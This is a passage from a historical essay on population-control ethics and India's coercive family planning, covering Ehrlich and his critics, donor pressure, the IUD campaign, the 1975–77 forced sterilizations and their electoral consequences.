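and more men would become eligible all the time. About one Indian child in five then died before the age of five, so a father of three small children could not count on all of them growing up.

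Ehrlich had said that Americans should face compulsion only if voluntary methods failed. Most Indian villagers had never had a fair chance to use effective voluntary methods. Ehrlich might have replied that India had already tried the voluntary approach, since its programme dated from the early 1950s, but even Davis, a critic of family planning, complained that the programme had wasted its early years on the rhythm method, one of the least effective available.

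In the book's last chapter, Ehrlich asked "What if I'm wrong?" and answered with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe bet because a believer who is mistaken loses nothing. Ehrlich argued that his policies would save the world if he was right, and that people would still be better fed, better housed and happier if he was wrong. The only loss he considered was a population smaller than the Earth could support, which later generations could easily make up. He left out the men whom surgeons would have sterilized by force for no reason. Because of that harm, his policies were not a safe bet, and the case for them depends heavily on how likely his forecast was.

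### Conditions for using force

The best-known reply, also published in *Science*, was *Ethics and Population Limitation* (1972) by Daniel Callahan, a philosopher and co-founder of the Hastings Center, a research institute for medical ethics. Callahan did not rule out coercion, but he gave freedom of choice priority over other values and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to restrict it. A government first had to give voluntary methods a full and fair trial. If coercion still proved necessary, the government should choose the policy that used the least of it, affected the fewest people, interfered with the narrowest range of rights, left room for conscientious refusal, set the fewest precedents for other coercion, and could be reversed most quickly if conditions changed.

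Compulsory vasectomy does badly on nearly all of Callahan's conditions. It would have reached tens of millions of men, interfered with their bodies, and been nearly irreversible, and the harvest forecasts used to justify it proved wrong within about three years. A tax on third children does much better because a government can repeal it the following year. The conditions give less guidance on how serious a danger must be to justify any coercion, so two people who accept them all could still disagree about whether India's situation in 1968 justified it.

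*Bitter Pills* (1982), by the Harvard social scientist Donald Warwick, drew on fieldwork on population programmes in eight countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Mexico and the Philippines. Warwick found that planners tended to treat a programme as a machine that experts designed, officials started and clients accepted. But field workers had their own loyalties and worried about their jobs, and local leaders and patients could support a programme or quietly undermine it. This is a serious problem for the scholars who defended compulsion in theory. Junior officials with quotas or grudges would have carried out both Hardin's agreed rules and Boulding's market in the villages, and their conduct would have determined how people experienced the policy.

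Forty years later, the philosopher Sarah Conly again defended a limit on births in *One Child* (2016). She accepted that people have a strong interest in raising a child, but thought one child satisfies it. She also held that nobody has a right to do something that will seriously harm others if enough people do it. She concluded that a government may limit couples to one child, because continued population growth would cause serious environmental harm. She rejected forced abortion and forced sterilization, and preferred education, free contraception and incentives, with fines or taxes for people who exceeded the limit.

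Conly's version is much more humane than Ehrlich's, and her point about rights has some force. Most people accept that a right to drive does not include a right to drive as fast as one likes. Her argument is weaker on whether the limit would prevent the harm. *Human Population Reduction Is Not a Quick Fix for Environmental Problems* (Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook, 2014) projected that even if the whole world moved to one child per woman during this century, there would still be between five and ten billion people in 2100, because so many future parents have already been born. Cleaner energy or a tax on pollution could work in a fraction of that time. A fine also takes money from the household of a new baby, who had no say in the matter.

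### The dispute over Ehrlich's record

Ehrlich, who died on 13 March 2026 aged 93, seems never to have given up the cost-shifting argument. In a 2015 *New York Times* documentary, he compared letting women have as many babies as they want to letting everyone throw garbage into a neighbour's backyard.

On 18 November 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a tribute to Paul Ehrlich. Bolt (2026), *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, attacked it on the website Townhall on 1 December. Two days later the journalist Jerusalem Demsas criticized it more fully in the magazine *The Argument*. According to Demsas (2026), *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, the tribute called Ehrlich a "visionary" and dwelt on his butterfly research. It gave *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph, which put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Demsas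 thought that a journal praising Ehrlich's vision should say what it was, including the helicopters and surgical instruments he wanted sent to India.

She is right about what he proposed, although the three-child threshold was Chandrasekhar's idea, which Ehrlich endorsed. Her headline goes too far. Mongabay (2026), an environmental news site, said his famine forecasts were too stark but also credited his research on extinction risk and the break-up of habitats. His errors about famine don't undo that research. She also wrote that the policies he advocated "did" come to pass, with more than eight million sterilizations in India in 1976 and 1977. Policies of that kind were carried out, but this doesn't show that he caused them, since an Indian minister had proposed compulsory sterilization before Ehrlich's book came out.

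PNAS could easily have mentioned the subject. The geographer Danny Dorling did in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, which he wrote for *Nature* within a week of Ehrlich's death. He praised Ehrlich as a pioneer in the study of how species evolve together, and said his overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies. Population Connection, the group Ehrlich helped to found, calls the book "certainly problematic" for suggesting that coercion might be necessary.

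## Pressure from foreign donors on poor countries

Ehrlich complained in 1968 that the United States had put too little pressure on India. By then American foundations had been advising India's family planners for more than a decade, and President Lyndon Johnson had spent about two years releasing food to the country in small instalments. Foreign donors paid for advisers, equipment and research for poor countries' birth control programmes, though they did not run them. Some of the governments they advised could not feed everyone without imported grain.

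### The donors

India's health minister in 1955, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, was a follower of Gandhi who disliked contraception. Douglas Ensminger, who ran the Ford Foundation's Delhi office, talked to her for an hour about population growth and poverty, and she asked if he could find experts to advise her. He had already found two consultants, and John D. Rockefeller III had promised to pay them himself so that they would not seem to represent a foundation. They recommended a semi-independent family planning board, and the government created one in 1956. The historian Gyan Prakash recounts this in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*.

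The Ford Foundation paid mainly for training, research, pilot projects and advisers, some of whom worked inside India's health ministry. One consultant designed an advertising campaign around an elephant that handed out leaflets. In *Prospects for Indian Agriculture* and a companion memorandum on family planning, the American ambassador, Chester Bowles (1967), put Ford's grants since 1959 at roughly $6 million. India had budgeted $306 million for family planning in its five-year plan at the time. But Ford had more influence than its small budget suggests. In 1965 an employee of the Population Council wrote that several Indians had told him their government did whatever Ford said about family planning. This is hearsay, but Ford did have 72 foreign professionals in India, its largest presence anywhere.

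Rockefeller had founded the Population Council, Berelson's organization, in 1952. It trained demographers and developed contraceptives, and it judged a method largely by how many births it could prevent across a whole population.

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) overtook Ford as the largest foreign donor to India's programme in 1966. Reimert Ravenholt, an epidemiologist, ran USAID's population work from 1966 to 1979 and spent over $1 billion worldwide, much of it on pills, condoms and equipment for sterilization. Unlike Davis, Ravenholt expected a great deal from contraceptives. He thought many more women would use them if they were easy to get, so he tried to flood villages with supplies. USAID came to measure such work in "couple-years of protection", the quantity of a contraceptive that would protect one couple for a year, such as 13 monthly packets of pills. The measure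 counted all the packets that clinics handed out, including any that women threw away. Ravenholt also helped fund the World Fertility Survey, which was a much better guide to what women needed because it asked women in about 40 poor countries how many children they had and wanted.

Congress often wanted USAID to move faster. It set aside $50 million of foreign aid only for family planning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published records. It also insisted that the money go only to voluntary programmes.

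In 1967 the United Nations set up a population trust fund, which became the UN Fund for Population Activities. Under Rafael Salas, a former Philippine cabinet official, it paid for censuses, training and projects that governments requested. Governments wary of American money could accept the fund's grants more easily, although the United States was its largest contributor. The fund's reports listed grants by country and purpose, which gave readers little idea of how clinics treated patients.

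Robert McNamara, Johnson's former defence secretary, became president of the World Bank in 1968, and the Bank soon began lending for population projects. It lent $66 million for India's programme between 1972 and 1980. The first credit, of about $21 million in 1972, went largely on buildings, training and research in parts of two states. The Bank approved the second, of about $46 million, in 1980. Most of the money therefore came after the forced sterilizations of 1975 to 1977, although critics often cite the full $66 million as if it had paid for them.

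### Food in instalments

The monsoon failed in 1965, and India's grain harvest fell from a record 88 million tons to 72 million. The country had relied so heavily on American wheat that, when a reporter asked about its grain stocks, an Indian official answered that the reserves were in Kansas. An insider's account on the website The Globalist cites this remark as an example of what alarmed President Johnson. He stopped making long-term commitments and adopted what officials called a "short-tether policy", sending India enough grain for a month or a few months, after which it had to ask again.

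In November 1965 the US agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, and his Indian counterpart, Chidambaram Subramaniam, agreed on farm reforms in Rome. In December Robert Komer told President Johnson in his *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* that India might be 20 million tons short of food. He suggested raising monthly shipments from 500,000 to 750,000 tons, which would look generous while letting the United States "retain full bargaining leverage". At India's average ration in 1966, 500,000 tons would feed about 40 million people for a month.

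The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* records Subramaniam's complaint that he could not plan how to use his stocks without longer commitments. Johnson was unmoved. India had been criticizing his war in Vietnam, and he told Freeman in a recorded call from February 1966 (the Miller Center's *No “One-Way Deal”*) that he wanted something in return for aid.

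Indira Gandhi, the new prime minister, visited Washington in March. Johnson then asked Congress to endorse another 3.5 million tons and invited other countries to match it. That November he held back again. Freeman had recommended sending 1.2 million tons, but Johnson replied that Freeman's memorandum made the best case he had seen for refusing, because it listed India's broken promises on fertilizer and farm investment. He also wanted Congress to share responsibility and Gandhi to "quit kicking us", according to the Office of the Historian. In December he released 900,000 tons after checking that Congress would support him, according to a newspaper report on the website India Before 91 (1966). In February 1967 he allotted two million tons at once and proposed up to three million more if other countries matched them.

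### Whether Johnson demanded birth control

Many later writers describe a simple exchange of wheat for birth control. *The War against Populations*, an essay in the New York University journal Confluence, repeats the claim that Johnson refused to ship wheat during the famine of 1966 until India agreed to a massive birth control programme. Prakash concedes that no record exists of what Johnson and Gandhi said about food and population, but writes that the Americans had "clearly" used aid as leverage on population.

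The conditions in Komer's memorandum and in the November calls concern farming, money and diplomacy, not births. In his public message of March 1966, printed in the Congressional Record (1966), Johnson attributed the policy to India. He wrote that its government believed the food problem had no solution without population control, and that the choice lay between a humane programme and "the brutal curb that is imposed by famine". In *Special Message to the Congress on Food for India*, Johnson (1967) listed "stepped up family planning" among eight steps that India had taken, and called for voluntary programmes.

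Other evidence suggests that the United States did apply pressure. The food aid law that Congress passed in late 1966 required the president to consider a country's efforts on population growth as well as food production. Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides, recalled in a 1991 memoir that Johnson had refused, in very crude language, to waste foreign aid on countries that would not deal with their population problems. A government that needed American grain every month would have known Johnson's position even without a written demand.

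Johnson probably linked food aid to lowering births, but he did not make India start its programme. India began its mass IUD campaign in the spring of 1965, before the food crisis. Indira Gandhi had also pressed for payments to women who accepted the device while she was still information minister, before she negotiated with Johnson as prime minister. American pressure may have made the existing campaign larger and faster.

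The farm conditions are much better documented and easier to defend, since more fertilizer and better prices for farmers helped feed the people whose food was at stake. But Johnson was still threatening to withhold food from hungry people to change their government's behaviour, and some of what he wanted, such as less criticism of his foreign policy, did not help them.

### The IUD campaign

The Population Council began funding research on the IUD in 1959. Planners liked the device because a woman had to agree to it only once, and then needed medical help to have it removed if she changed her mind. At a 1962 Council conference in New York, the obstetrician Alan Guttmacher called for "birth control for a nation". Another doctor, Robert Wilson, said that "perhaps the individual patient is expendable", particularly if an infection left her sterile but did not kill her. The historian Mytheli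 Sreenivas found both remarks in the conference proceedings (*Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, 2021).

India adopted a plastic IUD called the Lippes loop after only a few trials. Time reported that of 2,839 Indian women fitted with it in one year, 11 became pregnant, five of them after removal. That is an excellent result for a contraceptive, but it doesn't measure bleeding, pain or infection. The Council then gave India about a million loops, and Ford paid for a factory to make more. The donated loops arrived unsterilized, with one inserter for every 20. Many of the doctors who inserted them in crowded camps and mobile vans had little training.

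Officials set targets for inserting loops in four million women, and doctors inserted about 800,000 in the first year. In October 1966, when numbers were falling short, the health ministry began paying the states 11 rupees per insertion, to be divided among the woman, the medical staff and the "motivator" who had brought her in. According to Bowles, landless labourers earned two or three rupees a day, so the full payment equalled about four or five days' wages. A motivator could be a neighbour, a husband or a local official, needed no training, and was paid the same whether or not the woman was still healthy a month later.

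Some doctors relied on threats rather than payment. Sreenivas describes a medical officer on Assam's tea estates who dealt with three girls under 13 who had married illegally and miscarried. He told their husbands to either get the girls to "volunteer" for a loop or go to the police station.

The campaign collapsed within about two years. Women bled heavily, received little follow-up care and sometimes could not find anyone willing to remove the device, and they told other women. Bowles hoped for two million insertions in the year to March 1968, but the government recorded about 670,000, and fewer than half a million the year after. India's family planning minister blamed rumours that loops caused cancer or death, and accused village midwives of spreading them. The rumour about cancer was false, but women had good reason to distrust a programme whose doctors ignored them when they complained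 of bleeding.

Even a successful campaign would have had a modest effect. The American embassy estimated that a million insertions would prevent 500,000 births. At that rate, the 1.8 million loops that doctors had inserted by mid-1967 would prevent

1,800,000 × 0.5 = 900,000 births

spread over several years, in a country with 21 million births a year.

The embassy thought each sterilization prevented three times as many births as a loop, and the government had begun paying the states 30 rupees for a vasectomy. Bihar had been one of the least successful states at recruiting people for either method until famine struck. About 100,000 people there accepted a loop or sterilization in 1966–67 and 200,000 the next year, most of them choosing sterilization, which paid more. The number of people accepting also jumped in drought-stricken Madhya Pradesh. Some of these people surely wanted no more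 children, but so many are unlikely to have decided this just as their crops failed.

### Praise, payments and a prize

Donors had many warnings from the 1960s onward that targets and payments could lead to abuse. Yet World Bank president Robert McNamara visited India in November 1976, while officials were sterilizing people by force, and said the country was "at long last" dealing effectively with its population problem.

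In the 1980s, the government of Bangladesh gave people who agreed to sterilization 175 taka (about $7) and a sari for women or a sarong-like lungi for men. USAID supplied most of the money. Officially, the cash covered travel, food and lost wages. The recruiter received a separate fee. In *Food, Saris and Sterilization* (1985), Betsy Hartmann and Hilary Standing reported that after floods in 1984, some local officials told destitute women they would get relief wheat only if they agreed to the operation.

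The demographers John Cleland and Parker Mauldin later studied the payments in *The Promotion of Family Planning by Financial Payments* (1991). They concluded that most people who were sterilized had thought about it and wanted no more children, though money had played a part for many of the poorest, especially men. They were more worried about the recruiters' fees, because these gave freelance agents an interest in promoting sterilization over other methods. Their findings are a fair defence of many of the patients' decisions, but they don't justify withholding relief wheat from destitute women, which was plainly coercion.

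In 1983 the UN gave its first Population Award jointly to Indira Gandhi, whose government had carried out the forced sterilizations of the 1970s, and to Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of China's birth limits. The UN population fund had already committed $50 million to China. Theodore Schultz, a Nobel prize-winning economist advising on the award, dissociated himself from it in protest. The committee of UN member states that chose the winners seems to have rewarded governments for the scale of their programmes without asking how they achieved it.

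### Foreign and Indian responsibility before 1975

*Fatal Misconception* (2008), by the Columbia University historian Matthew Connelly, is the best-known history of these donors. Connelly describes a transnational network of foundations, UN agencies, and experts who moved easily between these organizations and did not answer to the people whose lives they planned. He argues that their basic mistake was to think they knew other people's interests better than those people did.

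Sreenivas objects to histories that present India as merely the setting for events driven by Europe and the United States. Indians had debated population and poverty since the nineteenth century, and in 1952 India became the first country to adopt a state programme to limit population growth. Some of its supporters were feminists who wanted women to have better health and more control over their lives. Others had uglier motives. In 1940 a planning committee of the Congress party, which led the independence movement, warned that "inferior social strata" would predominate because the upper castes used more contraception.

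The history of the payments supports both accounts. Madras was the first Indian state to offer cash for sterilization. R. A. Gopalaswami, a former census commissioner who promoted the policy there, thought middle-class couples could look after themselves but the state should rely on surgery to limit poor families. Consultants from Ford, the UN, the World Bank and the International Planned Parenthood Federation then advised the national government to adopt payments, and it did so in 1966. India would very probably have had a sterilization programme without foreign help. The IUD campaign would have been less likely, at least at such speed, without the Council's free loops and Ford's pilot project.

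Foreign donors never supplied more than a tenth of India's health budget, so Indian governments could have refused much of their advice. Those governments were also accountable to Indian voters, unlike the Ford Foundation and the World Bank. But elections did little to protect a woman whose doctor refused to remove her intrauterine device.

Indian and foreign planners had more in common with each other than with the villagers. Dhanvanthi Rama Rau, a leader of India's family planning movement, recalled village women telling her that children tended the fields and looked after their parents in old age. She found their reasoning thoughtful and had little to say in reply. In a village near Aligarh, women told a visiting family planner that they wanted a school for their daughters. Health workers in Bombay found that mothers would come to a clinic if it gave their children milk, so they used the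 milk to bring mothers in for talks about birth control.

Pressure for compulsion came from within India as well as from foreign donors. In 1967 the Indian cabinet rejected Chandrasekhar's proposal for compulsory sterilization. Three years later, a Ford Foundation report to the Indian government suggested that the urgency of the population problem might justify it.

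## Forced sterilization in India, 1975 to 1977

After the cabinet rejected compulsory sterilization in 1967, the Indian government kept to payments, targets and advertising. From 1971 it also ran vasectomy camps, temporary field hospitals where surgeons operated on thousands of men. The annual number of sterilizations reached about three million in 1972–73, then fell after the oil crisis squeezed the budget. In April 1975, as Prakash recounts, the government's family planning council proposed reviving the programme with larger payments, two months before a court convicted the prime minister.

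### The Emergency and the population policy

On 12 June 1975 the Allahabad High Court found Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice in the 1971 election, which endangered her position. On 25 June her government declared a state of emergency, and police arrested 676 politicians that night. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) cites an Amnesty International estimate that the authorities jailed 140,000 people without trial over the next 21 months. Censors controlled the newspapers. In April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners could not challenge their detention while the Emergency lasted.

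Indira Gandhi announced a 20-point economic programme within days, but it did not include family planning. Her younger son Sanjay, who held no government office, put family planning at the centre of his own five-point programme in February 1976. The other four points were planting trees, banning dowry, teaching adults to read and ending caste distinctions (Singh and Vincent, 2026, *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence*). His mother had already made the case for force in January, when she told a meeting of doctors that "some personal rights have to be kept in abeyance" for the sake of the nation's right to live and to progress.

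Karan Singh, the health minister, announced a National Population Policy on 16 April. In 1974 he had told a UN conference in Bucharest that development was the best contraceptive. Now he said that waiting for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate was not a practical solution, because "the time factor is so pressing". This was the emergency argument that gentler methods would be too slow. He also said the public was ready for much more stringent measures. Gulhati (1977), then working at the World Bank, pointed out in *India's Population Policy* that the government offered no evidence that the public was ready.

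The policy raised the payment for sterilization to 150 rupees for people with two children or fewer, 100 rupees for those with three and 70 rupees for those with four or more. It also proposed a higher minimum age of marriage and more schooling for girls. The central government would make 8% of its aid to each state depend on family planning results, and a state would no longer gain seats in parliament or a larger share of revenue as its population grew.

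Karan Singh stopped short of a national law on compulsory sterilization, but he had no objection in principle. Scott, in *Gender and Power*, quotes his explanation that India lacked the medical and administrative capacity to implement one. Singh told the states that those with adequate facilities could pass their own laws.

Maharashtra tried to make sterilization compulsory. Its health minister said the government had tried "every trick in the book" and had now reached the last chapter. In August 1976 the state legislature passed a bill requiring a man to be sterilized within 180 days of the birth of his third child. Hannah Johnson writes in *Questions of Ethics* that men who refused would have faced jail, and that if a wife became pregnant anyway, doctors would have aborted the pregnancy and operated on the husband again. The central government sent the bill back for review, and the president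 never signed it. Punjab and Haryana had been considering similar laws and waited to see what happened.

The constitution had left family planning to the states. The 42nd Amendment, which parliament passed in November 1976, let the central government legislate on it too. Singh and Vincent place this change before the population policy, but the family planning clause took effect only in January 1977, when the campaign was nearly over. So officials sterilized more than eight million people in a year without a law making the operation compulsory.

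### From the ministry to the village

The government had used targets since 1966, and Gulhati describes how they worked. The family planning department in Delhi started with the birth rate it wanted, calculated how many procedures would achieve it, and divided them among the states. The states divided their shares among districts, which divided theirs among health centres serving about 100,000 people each. The health centres gave quotas to individual workers, who had no say in the number. Many centres kept such poor records that nobody knew how many couples in the area might want the operation.

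During the Emergency, chief ministers competed to raise their states' sterilization targets above the ones the central government had set. Reuters, quoted by Scott, reported that the targets had become "something of a national game". People outside the health service also had quotas, often teachers and, in some states, tax collectors and police officers. According to Pelras and Renk, many had to meet a quota every week and could lose their pay or their jobs if they failed. Some chief ministers risked losing office. District officers and police commissioners who did well won gold medals.

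The effect on a teacher with a quota is easy to work out. Let L be what he loses if he misses it, p the amount by which bringing in one more man reduces the chance of that loss, and c the trouble and risk of putting pressure on the man. The teacher has a reason to do it if

pL > c

The formula leaves out the harm to the man. Health workers had lost pay over missed targets before 1975, but the Emergency raised L for many more officials. It also lowered c, because a villager threatened by the teacher could not expect help from a judge or a newspaper.

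Officials could threaten people in many ways because the Indian state, as Gulhati notes, was an employer, a lender, a landlord and the issuer of licences, permits and ration cards. In August 1976 the deputy health minister told parliament which "privileges and concessions" people might lose if they had too many children or refused sterilization. They included maternity leave, loans, housing, land, free medical treatment, school allowances and government jobs. Some officials also stopped salaries or refused ration cards. Losing a loan might count as a disincentive, but taking away a poor family's wages or cheap grain is coercion. A person could usually avoid all these penalties by showing a sterilization certificate.

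The finance secretary of Haryana ordered that no state employee would be exempt from sterilization merely because their spouse had an IUD. An IUD would have counted if the purpose had been to prevent births, but Haryana's officials were answerable for the number of operations.

The anthropologist Emma Tarlo later interviewed people in a Delhi resettlement colony for her book *Unsettling Memories* (2003). One man told her, "The officers said you could keep your job only if you got sterilised". The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025) quotes him and Amina Hasan, who remembered men near Aligarh hiding in fields and wells when officials came. Tarlo found that residents could secure a plot of land by getting someone else to have the operation. People with a little money therefore paid poorer men to go in their place, so the pressure that began with a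 chief minister's fear of losing office could be passed down to labourers.

The rules excluded people who were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children. Doctors could see who was being sterilized and might have stopped some of the operations that broke these rules, but one doctor later testified that civil officers "habitually brushed aside objections raised by doctors" because they were keen to fill their quotas.

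The targets also help explain why officials mostly pursued men. A surgeon can perform a vasectomy in about 15 minutes under local anaesthetic, while a tubal ligation takes longer and is riskier. After visiting Uttar Pradesh in September 1976, Serla Grewal, a senior health ministry official, reported a "healthy trend" of more vasectomies and fewer tubal ligations. She thought this shift was one of the main reasons the state had caught up despite its poor facilities.

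Planners had reason to expect abuses. In a survey of seven districts of Uttar Pradesh in 1968–69, 62% of the men with vasectomies had a wife aged 38 or over, at least five children, or both. An earlier check in one district found that 49% of the men were over 50, compared with 14% in the official records. Workers had met their targets with men who were unlikely to have more children, and had falsified the men's ages.

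### Turkman Gate and Uttawar

Turkman Gate is a largely Muslim quarter of Old Delhi. In April 1976 the authorities began demolishing homes there as part of slum clearance, Sanjay Gandhi's other main project, and a sterilization clinic opened nearby in the same week. Residents were losing their homes, and officials might demand a sterilization certificate before giving them land elsewhere. When they protested, the police opened fire. The proceedings of the Lok Sabha (1977), the lower house of parliament, date the shooting to 19 April, three days after Karan Singh's announcement. The official count was six dead, but other estimates range from eight to more than 20. The demolitions were the immediate cause of the protest, and sterilization made residents more afraid of what would follow, although writers often describe Turkman Gate as a massacre of people resisting sterilization.

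Uttawar, a village in Haryana whose people are mostly Meos, a Muslim community, is a clearer case. Around 800 of them had refused to cooperate with the sterilization campaign. Officials cut off the electricity and registered false cases against villagers for possessing firearms. The village elders offered to send men for sterilization after the planting season, but the officials would not wait.

The Tribune's *Forced sterilisation haunts Palwal village decades after Emergency* reports the memories of men who were there when police arrived before dawn with rifles and tear gas. Muhammad Yakoob, then a father of four, recalled orders over loudspeakers for every male over 15 to go to the school ground while mounted police surrounded the village. Mohammad Deenu gave himself up so that younger men could escape. Shaguf Malik said doctors sterilized him at 18, while his wife was pregnant with their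 first child.

Scott, drawing on the official inquiry, writes that police took 180 men away for vasectomies. One of them pleaded that he had only one child, a daughter. Medical staff confirmed that the doctor at first refused to operate but gave in to police pressure. Later accounts often say that surgeons sterilized 800 men, a figure that may have come from the number who had refused. Scott dates the raid to 6 December 1976, but the villagers and most other accounts put it in November.

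In either month, the country had already passed the central government's target for the year of about 4.3 million sterilizations, as officials had reported nearly five million by the end of October. So Delhi's quota does not fully explain the raid. The inquiry concluded that officials had "planned deliberately" to punish the village for its refusal. Some may also have feared that neighbouring villages would follow Uttawar's example.

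Police used surgery as a punishment elsewhere too. After riots in Muzaffarnagar, Uttar Pradesh, in October 1976, they seized rickshaw drivers and stallholders and forced them to have vasectomies. Two days later they rounded up more "volunteers", including two men over 75 and two boys under 18.

### The official counts

After Indira Gandhi lost the election of March 1977, the new government appointed J. C. Shah, a retired chief justice, to investigate abuses under the Emergency. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reproduces the Shah Commission's figures for every state. The table gives some of these figures, and its last column shows operations in 1976–77 as a multiple of the central government's target.

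| State or territory | Sterilizations, 1975–76 | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilizations, 1976–77 | Multiple of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 22,510 | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 57,942 | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 112,000 | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 128,000 | 400,000 | 837,000 | 2.1 |
| Maharashtra | 611,000 | 562,000 | 833,000 | 1.5 |
| Tamil Nadu | 270,691 | 500,000 | 569,756 | 1.1 |
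| Kerala | 156,622 | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |
| All India | 2,624,755 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |

Singh and Vincent give a slightly higher total of 8.3 million for 1976–77. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, compared with about 1.5 million the year before. In September 1976 alone, officials reported 1.7 million sterilizations, about as many as in an average year over the previous decade. That is around 57,000 a day, nearly three times the pace of the 1,000 surgeons in the plan Ehrlich had supported.

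The true total may be somewhat lower. Gulhati doubted in 1977 that the whole increase was real, and people whose pay depended on the figures had a motive to inflate them. But if millions of the operations had been invented, the campaign would probably not have caused such widespread fear and anger.

Nobody knows how many of the operations were forced. There were about 5.5 million more than in the previous year, but that increase is a rough guide at best, because some of the additional people would have wanted the operation anyway, and some of those in the earlier year had accepted it out of hunger or under pressure. According to Pelras and Renk, the Shah Commission received 9,566 complaints of compulsion and 110,701 reports of operations on people who were ineligible. That is about one complaint of compulsion for every 850 operations in 1976–77, which is certainly a severe undercount of coercion.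 To complain, a man had to hear about the commission, trust it and admit publicly to a vasectomy that many of his neighbours equated with losing his manhood. A clerk who had agreed in order to keep his salary might not have thought he had been forced.

The commission also received 548 complaints that surgeons had sterilized unmarried people, and reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Pelras and Renk give 1,690 deaths. On the ministry's figures, the death rate over the two years was

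1,774 / (2,624,755 + 8,132,209) ≈ 1 in 6,000

This too may be an underestimate, because families had little to gain by reporting a death from infection weeks after the operation. The commission worked for a government led by Indira Gandhi's opponents, so it had a motive to stress the worst cases. But much of its evidence came from her own administration's orders, letters and minutes, which are harder to dismiss as partisan.

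### How much population alarm explains

Support for coercion clearly went well beyond Indira Gandhi's circle. Indian politicians had talked about population in terms of war long before the Emergency. In the 1960s Asoka Mehta, the planning minister, called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and said that, as in all wars, some people would get hurt. He accepted that penalties for large families had "an element of inhumanity", but compared them to a surgeon's knife that hurts for a while and then restores health. Gandhi's government later jailed him, and he became a fierce critic of the Emergency.

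The methods also predated 1975. Kerala and Mysore had started denying maternity leave to state employees with three or more children in the late 1960s. The historian Marika Vicziany argues that the programme was already coercive then, because it offered money to destitute people and used local magnates and district officials to recruit them. Poor villagers could not easily refuse such men, but her argument obscures the change in 1976, when the police took people who were trying to run away.

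Alarm about population doesn't explain the timing of forced sterilization. It was at least as strong in 1967, after two disastrous harvests, and the cabinet still rejected compulsion. The 1975–76 harvest was India's largest up to then, at about 121 million tonnes, so a fear of imminent famine would have been much more reasonable in 1967.

Rebecca Williams (2014), in *Storming the Citadels of Poverty*, argues that the government intended family planning as a technical solution to poverty. Officials had long believed that India could not develop until its population grew more slowly, so when Indira Gandhi made ending poverty the main purpose of the Emergency, sterilization became more important too. Williams thinks people have forgotten this motive and remember only arbitrary excess. Her account helps explain why so many officials cooperated. A district officer who believed that large families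 kept people poor could take away a labourer's ration card and think he was helping the man. Her account is less helpful in explaining why sterilizations suddenly increased in 1976, since planners had held the same belief for about 20 years.

Sanjay Gandhi's role better explains the timing. Writing in the Hindustan Times, Aiyar (2025) argues that Gandhi needed to consolidate his power within the Congress party and used family planning and slum clearance to do it. He toured the districts and pressed for results from chief ministers, who had good reason to want his approval. The state figures fit this account. Delhi, where he had most influence, and neighbouring Haryana, whose former chief minister Bansi Lal was a close ally, went furthest beyond their targets, while Kerala missed its target and Tamil Nadu only just passed its own. The comparison is imperfect because Maharashtra had already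 performed 611,000 sterilizations the year before, so it had less room for a sudden increase than Uttar Pradesh. But officials in Kerala had heard the same warnings about population as those in Haryana, so the warnings alone don't explain why the two states' results differed.

Sanjay Gandhi could not have had eight million people sterilized in a year without the programme he took over. It already had camps, surgeons, payments and quotas, and a generation of planners who thought the number of births was the government's business. People alarmed by population growth had built it, with help from foreign donors. The suspension of ordinary politics then let him use it against people who would otherwise have had some means of resisting.

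In January 1977 Indira Gandhi unexpectedly called an election, and the sterilization drive stopped almost at once. Population growth had not slowed since September, but her party now needed villagers' votes.

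## What the Indian campaign did to politics, births and trust

Congress had won every national election since independence, so most observers expected it to win again in March 1977. Instead it fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154, and Indira Gandhi lost her own seat.

### The 1977 election

Nearly all of Congress's losses came in the north and west. IndiaSpend's *90% of Hindi Voters Sealed Indira Gandhi's Fate* compares the two elections in the 12 states that cast most of the votes. Congress lost 168 seats across Uttar Pradesh, Bihar, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra, Gujarat and Rajasthan, and gained one across six southern and eastern states. Those six included Kerala, which had missed its sterilization target, and Tamil Nadu, which had only just met its own. In *The Issue that Inflamed India*, Malkin, then Time's New Delhi bureau chief, thought sterilization had done more than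 any other issue to cost Gandhi the election. One opposition slogan, a pun on her name, told voters to remove Indira and save their manhood.

The map is weak evidence by itself, because Sanjay Gandhi's influence and the new opposition coalition were also strongest in the north. The coalition's parties agreed to run only their best candidate in each district, according to a history quoted in the essay *India, 1977*. That matters a great deal under India's voting system, where a Congress candidate with 40% of the vote beats two rivals who have 30% each but loses to a single rival with 60%.

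Sur (2022), in *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy*, tried to isolate the effect of sterilization. He compared Congress candidates with other candidates, before and after the Emergency, in states where sterilizations had risen by different amounts. He estimated that an average rise lowered Congress's vote share by about three percentage points in elections from 1977 to 2019. His estimates for 1977 alone imply a loss of about seven points. IndiaSpend found that Congress's share fell from 52% to 38% in constituencies the party contested both before the Emergency and in 1977, so sterilization might explain about half of the drop, though the comparison is rough. Sur had only one sterilization figure per state but treated each constituency as separate evidence, which makes his results look more precise than they are.

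Pelras and Renk also found that Congress did worst in 1977 where coercion had been heaviest, but they saw no such pattern in later elections, except perhaps in 1989. Their result fits better with Gandhi's return to power in January 1980 with 353 seats. The campaign probably lost her many seats in 1977, and perhaps her majority, but most voters did not hold it against her for long.

### From men to women

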